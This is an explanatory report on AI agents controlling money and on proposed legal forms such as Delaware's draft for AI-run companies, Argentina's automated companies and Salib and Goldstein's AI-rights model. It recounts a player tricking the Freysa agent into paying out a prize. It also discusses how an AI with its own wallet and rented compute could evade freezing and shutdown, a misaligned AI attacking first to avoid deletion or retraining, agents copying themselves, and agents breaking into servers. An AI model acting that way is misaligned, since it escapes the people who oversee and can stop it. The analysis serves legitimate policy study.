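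The owner has the least power when the key is in sealed hardware, a protected part of a chip designed so that even the machine's operators cannot read what is inside. A program there can create a key and sign payments without revealing it. The operators can still switch the machine off, but unless they arranged a backup, the money will then be stuck. However, security researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware more than once.

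### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, created the chatbot Truth Terminal in 2024 and connected it to the social network X. Some people consider the chatbot the first AI millionaire, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. In July it told the investor Marc Andreessen that it needed money for hardware and "a chance to escape into the wild", and Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October an anonymous user created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on one of the chatbot's running jokes, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. A month later, GOAT's total market value exceeded $1 billion.

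Speculators gave large amounts of GOAT and similar currencies to Ayrey and the chatbot because an endorsement could raise the price. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) gives two figures for the peak value of the chatbot's holdings in 2025, $50 million and $66 million.

But a human controlled the money. IQ.wiki quotes Ayrey saying he managed the wallet, and adds that Truth Terminal could only produce text and memes, not trade. Ayrey also approved its posts. In January 2025 he arranged a private sale of about 15 million units of a donated currency called Fartcoin, according to CryptoRank. They were worth roughly $22 million at the market price.

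Ayrey was probably the legal owner too, because an AI cannot legally receive a gift. He has set up the Truth Collective, which he intends to be a nonprofit that owns the wallets until the law lets AIs own property. He had earlier suggested a trust, but a trust normally needs a beneficiary who can enforce it. Many US states make exceptions for pets and for certain purposes, with a human enforcing the trust instead, and a similar exception might work for an AI.

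Truth Terminal's posts persuaded people to part with a great deal of money, but Truth Terminal never had the power to spend any of that money.

### Freysa

Freysa came closer to controlling money. On November 22, 2024, its developers launched a game in which people paid to send messages to an AI that could release a prize pool but was instructed never to. Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* reports that the price of a message rose during the game to $444.36. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that after 482 attempts by 195 players, one player tricked the AI into misinterpreting the function that approved transfers, and it paid out about $47,000.

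The AI was instructed to assume that a "financial team" would act on its decision, but according to Starlog, a program on the blockchain made the payment automatically. It is less clear whether anyone else could have moved the money. onchainlu's *Freysa* describes a system that keeps Freysa's private keys in sealed hardware, and Plisio's *Freysa AI Explained* says that even the people who deployed Freysa cannot override its wallet. Neither establishes that this was true of the first prize pool.

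Until the payout, the pool most likely belonged to the organisers, who had collected the fees and promised the prize. The winner then gained legal ownership as well as control, because the rules invited players to trick the AI. If someone tricked the furniture shop's agent into sending $47,000, the fraudster would control the money, but the shopkeeper would still have a legal claim to it. Recovering it would be hard, because no bank can reverse a payment on a blockchain and she would have to find the fraudster.

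### How much do AI agents spend?

The most widely used payment system for AI agents is x402, which Coinbase developed with the internet company Cloudflare. When a program requests something that costs money, such as data, the seller's server replies with a price. The program signs a payment, usually in USDC, and another company submits it to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, here one dollar.

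Promotional figures for x402 are large, but estimates vary widely by source. In February 2026, KPMG published overall totals of 161 million transactions and $43.57 million. CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* cites three figures for payments over 30 days: $24 million from x402's own website, about $3 million from the data company Allium, and less than $2 million from Artemis, another data company. A study that Visa commissioned from Artemis counted about $15 million between May 2025 and April 21, 2026, after removing identified test payments and fake trading. Visa says the average payment was a fraction of a cent, but the study's totals give an average of about 14 cents.

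Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed breakdown of x402 payments in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*. They examined every payment they could identify on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments, over the 280 days to June 23, 2026. They grouped wallets that shared a source of funds or had suspiciously similar addresses, and checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the payer's group.

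| Where the payment went | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed group | 29.0 million | $23.9 million |
| To another wallet in a linked group | 87.2 million | $7.4 million |
| Outside any group they identified | 20.5 million | $12.8 million |
| Total | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |

Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. One operator used 337 wallets to make 31.6 million payments to its own hub, which sent 98% of the money back to the wallet that funded them. Inflating the number of payments costs the payer almost nothing because other companies cover the fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

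They could trace only $187,861 to services listed in x402's public catalogue. They estimated independent spending at between $187,861 and $20.3 million, because payments within linked groups might be real purchases by customers of one wallet company. Even the higher figure is less than half of what Truth Terminal's wallet held at its peak. Some of the payers may also have been ordinary scripts, which the blockchain records do not distinguish from AI systems.

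### Who owns money that nobody claims?

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that earns enough to pay for its server and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Suppose the furniture shopkeeper leaves behind such an agent, with $200,000 in a wallet that only it can use.

When she dies, the $200,000 passes to her heirs, even if they have never heard of the wallet. If she has no heirs, it generally goes to the state. If a company owned the money and was later dissolved, English law would give whatever was left to the Crown. So most money that people describe as belonging to no one has an owner who doesn't know about it or can't get at it.

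American states also take custody of property that its owner has not touched for several years, and California passed a law in October 2025 on how to do this with cryptocurrency. But these laws require a bank, exchange or other business to hand the property over. If only the AI has the key, no business can do that, and the state may have a good claim to the $200,000 but no way to collect it.

Property does become ownerless if the owner deliberately abandons it. The shopkeeper might announce that she was giving up all rights to the wallet so that the AI could be free. Under the usual common law rule, abandoned goods belong to the next person who takes possession of them intending to keep them. An AI cannot be that person, but the first human to obtain the key might be. Courts have hardly tested this rule on cryptocurrency, and someone who hacked a server to get the key would commit a crime.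 A founder who wanted to keep the money for the AI's use would do better to transfer it to a company without members, if a court would accept one.

### Taking action against the money

Courts have long been able to deal with property whose owner is missing. If a ship's owner does not pay for fuel, the supplier can ask a court to arrest the ship while it is in port. The owner can usually free it by providing security for the debt. If no one comes forward, the court can sell the ship and pay the supplier from the proceeds. Lawyers call this an action *in rem* (against a thing). Leibo and colleagues explain that this kind of action developed because ships can do great harm while their owners are far away or hidden behind other companies.

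American prosecutors use a similar procedure against cryptocurrency. In October 2025 they began a forfeiture case against about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth roughly $15 billion, which they linked to fraud run from Cambodia. The government already controlled the coins.

Leibo and colleagues propose a form of legal personhood for ownerless AI agents, so that a court could seize an agent's capital or "arrest" its software. A court can arrest and sell a ship even though the ship owns nothing, so the comparison with ships supports seizing the capital much better than it supports personhood. Legislators could extend the same procedure to an AI's wallet without making the AI a legal person.

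Enforcement would be harder than with a ship, because a court officer can keep a ship in port but cannot move money out of a wallet without its key. A judge could rule that the shopkeeper's $200,000 belonged to a claimant, and the AI could still spend it the next day. An AI can also create new wallets in seconds, so the court might have to follow the money from one address to another.

### Van Loon and the programs nobody owned

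Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hide where cryptocurrency came from. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a shared pool and later uses a password to withdraw the same amount to a different wallet. If enough people use the pool, outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. The developers could originally change the pool programs, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

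After North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money, the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, barring Americans from dealing with it. Six users sued, and the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them on November 26, 2024. The sanctions statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Judge Don Willett reasoned that property must be ownable, and that an owner can normally keep others out. He concluded that Tornado Cash's pool programs were not property because nobody could keep anyone out of them. He rejected the lower court's comparison of the programs to a vending machine because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

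The decision is narrow. It interpreted a sanctions statute and concerned the programs, not the users' deposits. Its reasoning does not suggest that money in an AI's wallet is ownerless, because whoever has the key to a wallet can exclude everyone else. The ruling would matter more for an AI that was itself an unchangeable program on a blockchain. But today's leading models are far too large to run on Ethereum, so they run on ordinary computers that somebody owns and can shut down.

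The sanctions had never stopped the programs from working, and Willett noted that anyone with an internet connection, including the North Koreans, could still use the pools. He acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the government's sanctions powers, but thought that Congress, not a court, should change the statute.

The Treasury did not appeal, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for decentralized finance, reports that in March 2025 the Treasury asked the lower court to limit the judgment to the unchangeable programs, then lifted the sanctions three days later.

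Prosecutors had more success against Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers. On August 6, 2025, a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Storm has asked the judge to acquit him. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that a retrial on the other charges is due to begin on April 26, 2027. Prosecuting a developer is a deterrent, but it would not recover money from an AI whose developer had died or was unknown.

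### What could stop an AI from using the money?

An AI with its own wallet still depends on companies. Exchanges convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, stablecoin issuers back the tokens that most AI agents use, and computing providers run the servers.

In the United States, the European Union and many other places, exchanges must identify their customers. This is a serious obstacle for an AI working alone, because it has no identity to verify, but a much smaller one if a human will help. A nominee like Er Beng Hwa, the Singapore director, might open an exchange account as readily as he lent his name to companies. The checks do help investigators, who can connect a wallet to a named customer and then find that wallet's other transactions on the public blockchain. But an AI does not need an exchange if the businesses it buys from accept cryptocurrency, as sellers on x402 do.

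Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at an address without having its key. In August 2022, Circle, which issues USDC, froze about $75,000 at addresses linked to Tornado Cash. A US statute passed in July 2025 will require issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order, starting no later than January 18, 2027. Because x402 payments are usually in USDC, the power to freeze tokens is a strong limit on most of what AI agents spend today.

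Freezing is a weak limit on an AI that holds bitcoin or ether, because no company issues them. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Less than two weeks later, Bybit's chief executive said that only about 3% had been frozen. But an AI that avoided stablecoins would risk its savings falling sharply in value while its bills stayed the same.

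Computing power is harder to do without, because an AI needs it all the time. If the AI runs on a model that only its developer can operate, the developer can shut it off however much money it holds. If it runs on a model that anyone can download, it can use any suitable rented machine. If it needs eight chips at $2 an hour each, it would spend about $140,000 a year, and a $50 million wallet would last more than 350 years. Earning the money would be much harder, since all the money that Ling and colleagues traced to named services would cover the same bill for only about 16 months.

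A computing provider can stop the AI by turning off its server, without needing the wallet's key. This may make it the strongest limit of the three, but the provider has to know which customer to cut off, and cloud companies have generally faced looser rules than exchanges about identifying customers. The AI might also have a copy running with another provider in a different country. If it could break into other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, it might not need to pay for computing.

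## What are Delaware and Argentina proposing for AI-run companies?

Delaware and Argentina have both drafted laws that would let an AI run a company openly, without a nominee director or a memberless LLC. Under both drafts, the AI manages the company, but the company is the legal person, so it owns the money and makes the contracts. Neither draft appears to have become law.

### Who is behind the Delaware draft?

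A draft bill in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, would create a new type of company called an artificial intelligence company (AIC). It would allow AICs only in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary trial in which officials let selected companies test something new under relaxed rules. The draft, Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2, 2026, and has no bill number or named sponsor. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, still described it as a proposal on November 19. The legislature named on the draft ended its last regular session in June, so a sponsor would have to introduce the bill in the new legislature, which meets in January 2027. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax and fees.

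Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) made the public case for the plan in July, in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. John Nay founded Norm Ai, which sells AI software for legal and regulatory compliance and, they write, leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for industry. They argue that a ban would fail and that a recognised legal form would give injured parties somebody to sue. They may be right, but Norm Ai has a commercial interest in the plan, since companies with AI managers would be natural customers for its software. Patibanda-Sanchez would also chair the committee that decides which companies to admit.

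On October 26, House Oversight Committee chair James Comer asked Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

### One member and an AI manager

An AIC has exactly one member. Under the draft's general rules, that member can be a person or an entity, as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe. But an applicant for the trial must be an entity formed under Delaware law, and the draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals. So in the trial, the furniture shopkeeper could not be the member herself, but a Delaware company she owned could.

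An AIC dissolves if it loses its member, and its operating agreement cannot change that. This rules out Bayern's method for the AIC itself. The draft also bars one AIC from being the member of another. But an ordinary Delaware LLC can be the member, and the draft does not require that LLC to have human owners. If the committee noticed that an LLC had no human owners, it would probably reject the LLC.

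The member has to name a human representative and a human contact for the committee, who can be the same person. The draft doesn't make either of them liable for the AIC's debts.

The AI runs the business and can decide to pay profits to the member. The draft makes the AI a legal agent of the AIC and counts it as a "person" where that word refers to the manager. Agency law would need this special exception before software could be an agent. The exception gives the AI no property and no right to sue on its own behalf.

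Some legal claims depend on what a defendant knew or intended, so the draft also presumes that the AI knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. For example, if the AI assures a supplier that the AIC can pay for 500 chairs when its own records show that it can't, the supplier could allege fraud without having to work out what was going on inside a neural network.

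The member keeps considerable power. It signs nearly all official filings and can retrain the AI. If the AIC has no AI manager, the member must run the business itself until it appoints a new one, which it must do within 30 days. Only the member can start a lawsuit in the AIC's name, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the AIC can sue at the AI's direction.

The member can also dissolve the AIC at any time. However, the draft does not include that power in its list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change, so an agreement could apparently remove it. An applicant must at least swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the AI.

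None of this amounts to supervision of daily decisions. The draft defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". The AI must document every action in a signed record, which the member may read but does not have to.

### When would the member have to pay?

The member must put in enough cash, or safe short-term securities, to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". This means the AIC must have enough capital for its kind of business and be able to pay its debts on time. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State would set, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. The AIC can't pay out profits if doing so would leave it inadequately capitalized.

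In return, the member has limited liability. If the AIC had adequate capital when it did something harmful, a claimant cannot make the member pay merely by arguing that the AIC was the member's tool or agent. But the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's registered purpose. The "should have known" standard gives the member a reason to monitor what kind of business the AI does, though not to check each order.

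It is hard to tell how much protection this gives, because two parts of the draft conflict. Suppose the minimum is $50,000, and the shopkeeper's AIC has debts of $120,000 and assets of $200,000, including $80,000 in cash, so it passes the numerical tests. Then its delivery robot injures a passer-by, and a court awards $1,000,000. The AIC now owes $1,120,000.

One section makes the AIC's debts solely its own and protects the member from paying them "by way of contribution or otherwise". On that rule, the shopkeeper's company loses whatever it invested in the AIC and nothing more. But another section obliges the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and lets the AIC's creditors enforce this. Read literally, it would require the member to pay in more than $970,000:

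$1,120,000 + $50,000 − $200,000 = $970,000.

The second reading would give the member a strong reason to supervise, but few companies would apply because an AIC would be riskier to own than an ordinary LLC. The first reading better fits Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's description of the plan. Even on that reading, the minimum capital helps. In the economic model of care, it raises the wealth that a court can reach, so an AIC could not be the penniless entity that Brakel fears. How much it helps depends on the minimum amount, which nobody has announced yet.

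The member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but these are a weak basis for supervision because only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so it would have to sue itself to enforce them.

### The committee, the customers and the end date

In Delaware, a committee with ten voting members would decide which companies to admit. The members are the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state Supreme Court, the chair of the state's AI Commission, two lawyers and two AI specialists chosen by the governor, and two people chosen by the Secretary of State. The governor also appoints the Secretary of State, so the governor's administration could supply seven of the ten votes. The Chief Justice's seat is awkward because disputes about these companies could reach the Supreme Court on appeal.

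The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application. It could exempt a company from specific state rules, including licensing requirements, but the agency responsible for a rule could veto the exemption. The company would still be subject to civil damages, criminal law and consumer protection law.

An AIC in the trial may test its business only on a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity. It could therefore sell chairs to a hotel company but not to a family. Before dealing with the hotel, it would have to disclose:

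- who its member is and its registration number
- that the trial gives the AIC and its member protection from some liability
- that Delaware does not endorse it
- when the test will end
- where to complain
- that disputes will go only to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, which sits without a jury

These warnings are useful, and the restriction to business customers removes much of the risk to consumers. But it doesn't protect bystanders, such as the person hit by the robot, who never agreed to deal with the company.

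An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Other financial businesses, such as insurers, could apply, but they would still need the usual licences unless the relevant agency agreed to waive them.

The Secretary of State could immediately suspend a participant in the test and order its AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe the participant had broken the law, acted outside its approved purpose or harmed the state's residents. The Attorney General or any creditor could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC for cause.

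The public would learn less. Quinn's article identifies "a big transparency question", and the draft supports that concern. Documents that companies submit to the committee are not public records, committee members must keep them confidential, and nobody can appeal a company's admission. The committee may publish interim reports but doesn't have to.

The trial would last 30 months and each test up to 24, so a company that registered more than six months after the trial opened would not get its full time. The law would expire 36 months after enactment, which might be before the final report appeared, because the trial could open as late as six months after enactment and the report is due up to six months after the last test ends. Legislators might therefore not yet have the full record that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write the trial would give them for deciding what to do next. The draft also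 leaves unclear what would happen to an AIC, or to its member's limited liability, if the AIC still existed when the law expired.

### What Argentina sent to Congress

Argentina's proposal is part of a bill to replace the country's general companies law, which dates from 1972. President Javier Milei's government sent the bill to Congress on May 29, 2026, and Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reported on June 1 that it had reached the Senate. According to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, the present law requires a company to have humans, or organisations that humans represent, behind it.

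According to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, Argentina's bill would let a company do business through AI agents without any employees, as long as its name included the word "Automated", and would create a separate type of company for DAOs. One lawyer told the Buenos Aires Herald that the bill would be the first of its kind in the world. Another pointed out that trading software already signs contracts and moves money, but always inside a company with human owners.

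Argentina's government promoted the plan as the creation of "non-human corporations". These could have human shareholders but would not need them, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). Officials also promised to leave AI itself unregulated and keep corporate tax low to attract AI businesses to the country.

The bill was less radical than its slogan, at least for DAOs. A DAO would need human administrators, whose names would go on the public register. The promoter who set it up would be personally liable for its early obligations until it was properly registered. If anti-money-laundering rules applied, the DAO would need a human compliance officer. It would also have to verify the identity of all its token holders. In these respects the bill was stricter than Tennessee's DAO law, which allows smart contracts to manage a DAO.

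The text required much less of automated companies. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the text let an AI make management decisions without specifying that a human had to be responsible. The Next Web cites legal commentary that still found a "human floor", because a director who configures or supervises the AI would remain answerable for what it does. That gives some protection, but only if the company has such a director.

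### Milei and Harari

In June Milei published an article in favour of non-human corporations and compared them to the Dutch East India Company, the seventeenth-century trading company that pioneered limited liability and tradable shares. Yuval Noah Harari replied that the same company had burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, built the city of Batavia there, and ruled the region from it as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires might become a "new Batavia". His main legal objection was that no human would be accountable for a non-human corporation's decisions. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with Harari and wrote that an AI agent deserves no more legal standing than a laptop.

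Milei answered on June 18 in an official statement, Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). His best argument is that if AI-run businesses are riskier than human ones, their victims have an even greater need for a company with identifiable assets they can claim against. This is true, but the assets help victims only if there are enough of them, and a careless founder could give an automated company very little. Delaware's draft at least tries to solve this problem by requiring minimum capital.

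Milei also said Harari contradicted himself by arguing both that an AI would behave recklessly because it can't be sent to prison and that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would be like death. Milei replied that an AI facing "death" has more to lose than a human executive facing prison, so AI-run companies may well be more cautious than ordinary ones. Harari's two claims are compatible, however, because an AI that would do anything to avoid bankruptcy might break the law if that was the easiest way to survive. A company close to failure also has little to lose from a gamble, because its creditors bear most of the loss. Nobody has run an experiment that would settle whether AI-run companies are more cautious.

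Milei assured readers that autonomous companies would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers do wrong. An autonomous company can be fined or dissolved, but it has no human manager to imprison.

Milei had the stronger argument about the Dutch East India Company, because the Dutch state had given it the power to wage war, make treaties and govern territory, and an Argentine automated company would have no such powers. But Milei had chosen the comparison himself. He regards governments in general as the greater danger, because a company must compete and can always fail. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition is part of the problem, since it pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI.

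### The August reversal

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation and the bill's main champion, defended it before a Senate committee on June 24. He told senators there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Critics raised doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

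Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reports that the bill then stalled until August 11, when the government revived the committee debate. Company lawyers and technology entrepreneurs gave evidence at one of the hearings, according to Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*. Some of the opposition was not about AI. In *Resolución Nº 14*, for example, the senate of Corrientes province objected to several articles that it thought might intrude on provincial powers.

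On August 19 Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, told the committee that automated companies would need a responsible person after all. She was responding to criticism from several invited speakers, and said she wanted to avoid no one being held responsible if one of these companies caused a disaster. iProfesional calls the change radical. It mainly affects automated companies, since the bill already required human administrators for DAOs.

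Bullrich's description left unclear whether the person responsible for an automated company must be human. She promised "concrete, physical, human" control, but also said that the management body should include at least one juristic person competent to control automated systems. Another company could therefore apparently fill the role. Unless the final wording rules it out, that company could be automated too, and the two could supervise each other, much like the two LLCs that own each other. Even a company with human staff might supervise hundreds of clients for a small fee, as nominee directors do. Britain's requirement of a human director prevents two automated companies from being each other's only supervisor, but doesn't stop one person from supervising hundreds of companies.

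Requiring the supervisor to be competent is a good idea, and most nominee rules don't do it. Er Beng Hwa, the Singaporean who was paid S$50 a year per company, would presumably not have met this requirement. But competence is useful only if the supervisor also has time to check what the AI does and the power to stop it.

Bullrich's wording was still under discussion, and iProfesional expected no vote by the full Senate before the second week of September. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill since. A separate proposal from the Cámara de Diputados, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and DAOs. Its title refers to human responsibility, and its listed subjects include identifying companies' real owners.

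### Who answers for the company?

| | Delaware AIC in the trial | Argentine automated company | Argentine DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must stand behind it | One Delaware entity, with a human representative | In May, nobody expressly; since August, a human or juristic person is planned | Human administrators |
| Who pays | The AIC, from its required capital; the member in some cases | The company; the responsible person's share is undecided | The company; administrators for serious misconduct; the promoter for obligations before registration |
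| Who can shut it down | The member, the Secretary of State or the Court of Chancery | A court, under general company law | It dissolves if its main program permanently fails; otherwise general company law |

An AI that still had a server and its own wallet could go on trading after the company it ran was dissolved. Delaware's draft addresses this by asking each applicant for a plan to stop the AI in an emergency, in addition to the sworn statement that the applicant can stop it. The responsible person in Bullrich's proposal might also be able to stop the AI, but as of August Bullrich had not explained whether the law would require this.

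## Would limited legal status make AI easier to control?

Some legal scholars think that denying AI systems all rights could make them harder to control, because an AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose. They would go further than Delaware's or Argentina's draft and let some AI systems, or companies built around them, hold property that a court could take away. If they are right, non-personhood could become a danger as AI grows more capable.

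### Why each side might strike first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the fullest case that limited legal status would make AI easier to control. It considers a future AI that is roughly as capable as people and is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not want. Under present law, its developer owns it and may delete or retrain it at will. The developer has good reason to do so, because a replacement with better goals would be worth more. An AI that foresees this has a reason to stop the developer first. Since the police and the government would probably take the developer's side, it also has a reason to disable them.

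The model has two players, humans and AI, and each can attack or keep the peace. An attack is an attempt to permanently disable the other side, so shutting down or retraining the AI counts as one. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| | Humans attack | Humans keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI keeps the peace | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each, or over 5,000 each with enough trade |

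Without trade, the AI does better by attacking, whether or not humans attack. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. Humans face the same payoffs, so in this prisoner's dilemma both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

The result depends on the assumption that a surprise attack yields more than peace. If a surprise attack yielded only 2,900, peace could last without any new rights. The model also assumes that fighting destroys resources, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein think the model does not yet apply, because humans can still switch off today's systems.

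Threatening the AI with punishment does not help in this game, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to fear. A right not to be deleted is also unreliable, because it benefits the AI at the expense of humans. They would be tempted to repeal it, and the AI could foresee that.

### How trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead let such an AI make contracts, own property and sue people who injure it. It could then offer a vaccine design in return for computing time, and a court would enforce the deal. In their model, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has a total of 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack.

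This calculation gives a distant gain the same weight as an immediate one. According to the article, discounting later gains would in general only mean that more trades were needed, but that isn't always true. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it, an endless series is worth

3/(1 − *d*),

which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If *d* is 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000 and a surprise attack is still better. Billions of trades a year would put *d* extremely close to 1, so the argument can survive this correction. But trade has to be very frequent or very profitable, and both sides must expect it to last.

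Even then, peace is not certain. If humans are going to attack, the AI still does better by attacking too, so each side must trust the other. When peace is worth 5,001, a side should keep it only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other side will, but when peace is worth 10,000, being 17% sure is enough. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, while AI is still weak, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

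They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between humans. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence is encouraging but not decisive, since Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. The evidence is also about people, who can't copy themselves and generally still need one another's work.

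### Would an AI still need people?

An AI that can do everything better than people might still hire them. Salib and Goldstein compare it to a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in fees, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. Economists call this comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers if it had more valuable uses for its own computing time.

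Whether limited legal status would make an AI easier to control depends on what the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. But people need energy, and an AI short of energy might prefer to take theirs and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in that case, and also if the AI is so strong that it could win a war with few losses.

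Owning property could help an AI become that strong. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* takes no side but raises the same concern, that personhood would let AI systems legally accumulate resources and power. To limit this risk, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI any right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its affairs private. They would also restrict spending on weapons and political influence, and set penalties according to how much a violation helped the AI gain power. These limits are sensible, but officials would have to enforce them against systems at least as capable as themselves.

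The plan could also speed up gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose control peacefully, even if it prevented a violent loss of control. In Davidson's example, human owners of capital receive all 200 units of the economy's output because AI systems earn nothing. If AI could keep what it earned, some of that wealth would belong to AI from the start.

### Which AI did it?

A court cannot penalise an AI unless it knows which one to penalise. *How to Count AIs*, which Salib and Goldstein wrote with Yonathan Arbel, describes a hypothetical person who lets an AI speed up their home internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself, which bring in systems from other companies. Three months later, federal agents report that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the systems involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one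 that approved the change.

The article distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity connects an AI's act to a human principal, so that the law can hold the right person responsible. Thick identity picks out one AI, or a group of AIs with the same goals, as a lasting unit that the law can reward or punish. Thin identity is enough to make the furniture shopkeeper pay for her agent's order. Thick identity matters if the agent acts without telling her and the law is meant to deter the agent itself.

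The proposed solution to both is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the manager could pass on limited permissions to other AIs. The law would treat an act as the company's only if it carried the certificate.

Suppose the shopkeeper owns an A-corp, and its manager allows a buying agent to spend up to $20,000. If the agent orders 500 chairs at $40 each, the certificate shows the supplier that the company has agreed to pay, and the register links the company to the shopkeeper. This solves thin identity for contracts but works less well for wrongdoing, because an AI breaking into a network has no reason to attach its certificate. The article concludes that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discusses legal mandates. A mandate would help most if companies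 that sell computing power had to refuse uncertified customers.

Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, so an AI managing a company has reason not to share control with other AIs that would spend the company's resources on something else. Companies with careless managers should eventually go bankrupt, leaving those that pursue consistent goals and care about losing money in court.

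Competition could plausibly keep AI managers from pursuing their own interests, but it has not stopped human managers from doing so in companies that survive for decades. Copying is a harder problem, because ten legally separate A-corps could in effect be run by one AI. If the companies are equally rich and their managers have identical goals, a judgment that bankrupts one company takes only a tenth of the resources serving those goals. The managers might accept that loss as a business expense.

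### Agents that nobody owns

An A-corp needs a human owner, so it does not help with an agent whose owner has died or disappeared. Leibo and colleagues propose a limited form of personhood for such agents. Lawmakers could make an ownerless agent answerable for its debts without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

Limited legal status would fill a gap in contract law, because a supplier who delivers goods to an ownerless AI agent may now have no one to sue for payment. If the agent were a legal person, it would owe the money itself, and a court could divide its assets among its creditors.

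Limited legal status could lead owners to abandon risky agents on purpose. If an owner could end her liability by releasing her agent with $1,000 in its wallet, she would be most tempted to do so when the agent had become dangerous. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by keeping the last known owner liable and treating the agent as a legal person only when no owner could be found. Even then, personhood would not make the agent's wallet or server easier to reach.

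### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without having to give them rights. Developers would train agents to refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious employee would. Salib and Goldstein say that under this proposal the AI would obey the law for its own sake, whereas their own plan adds outside penalties such as fines.

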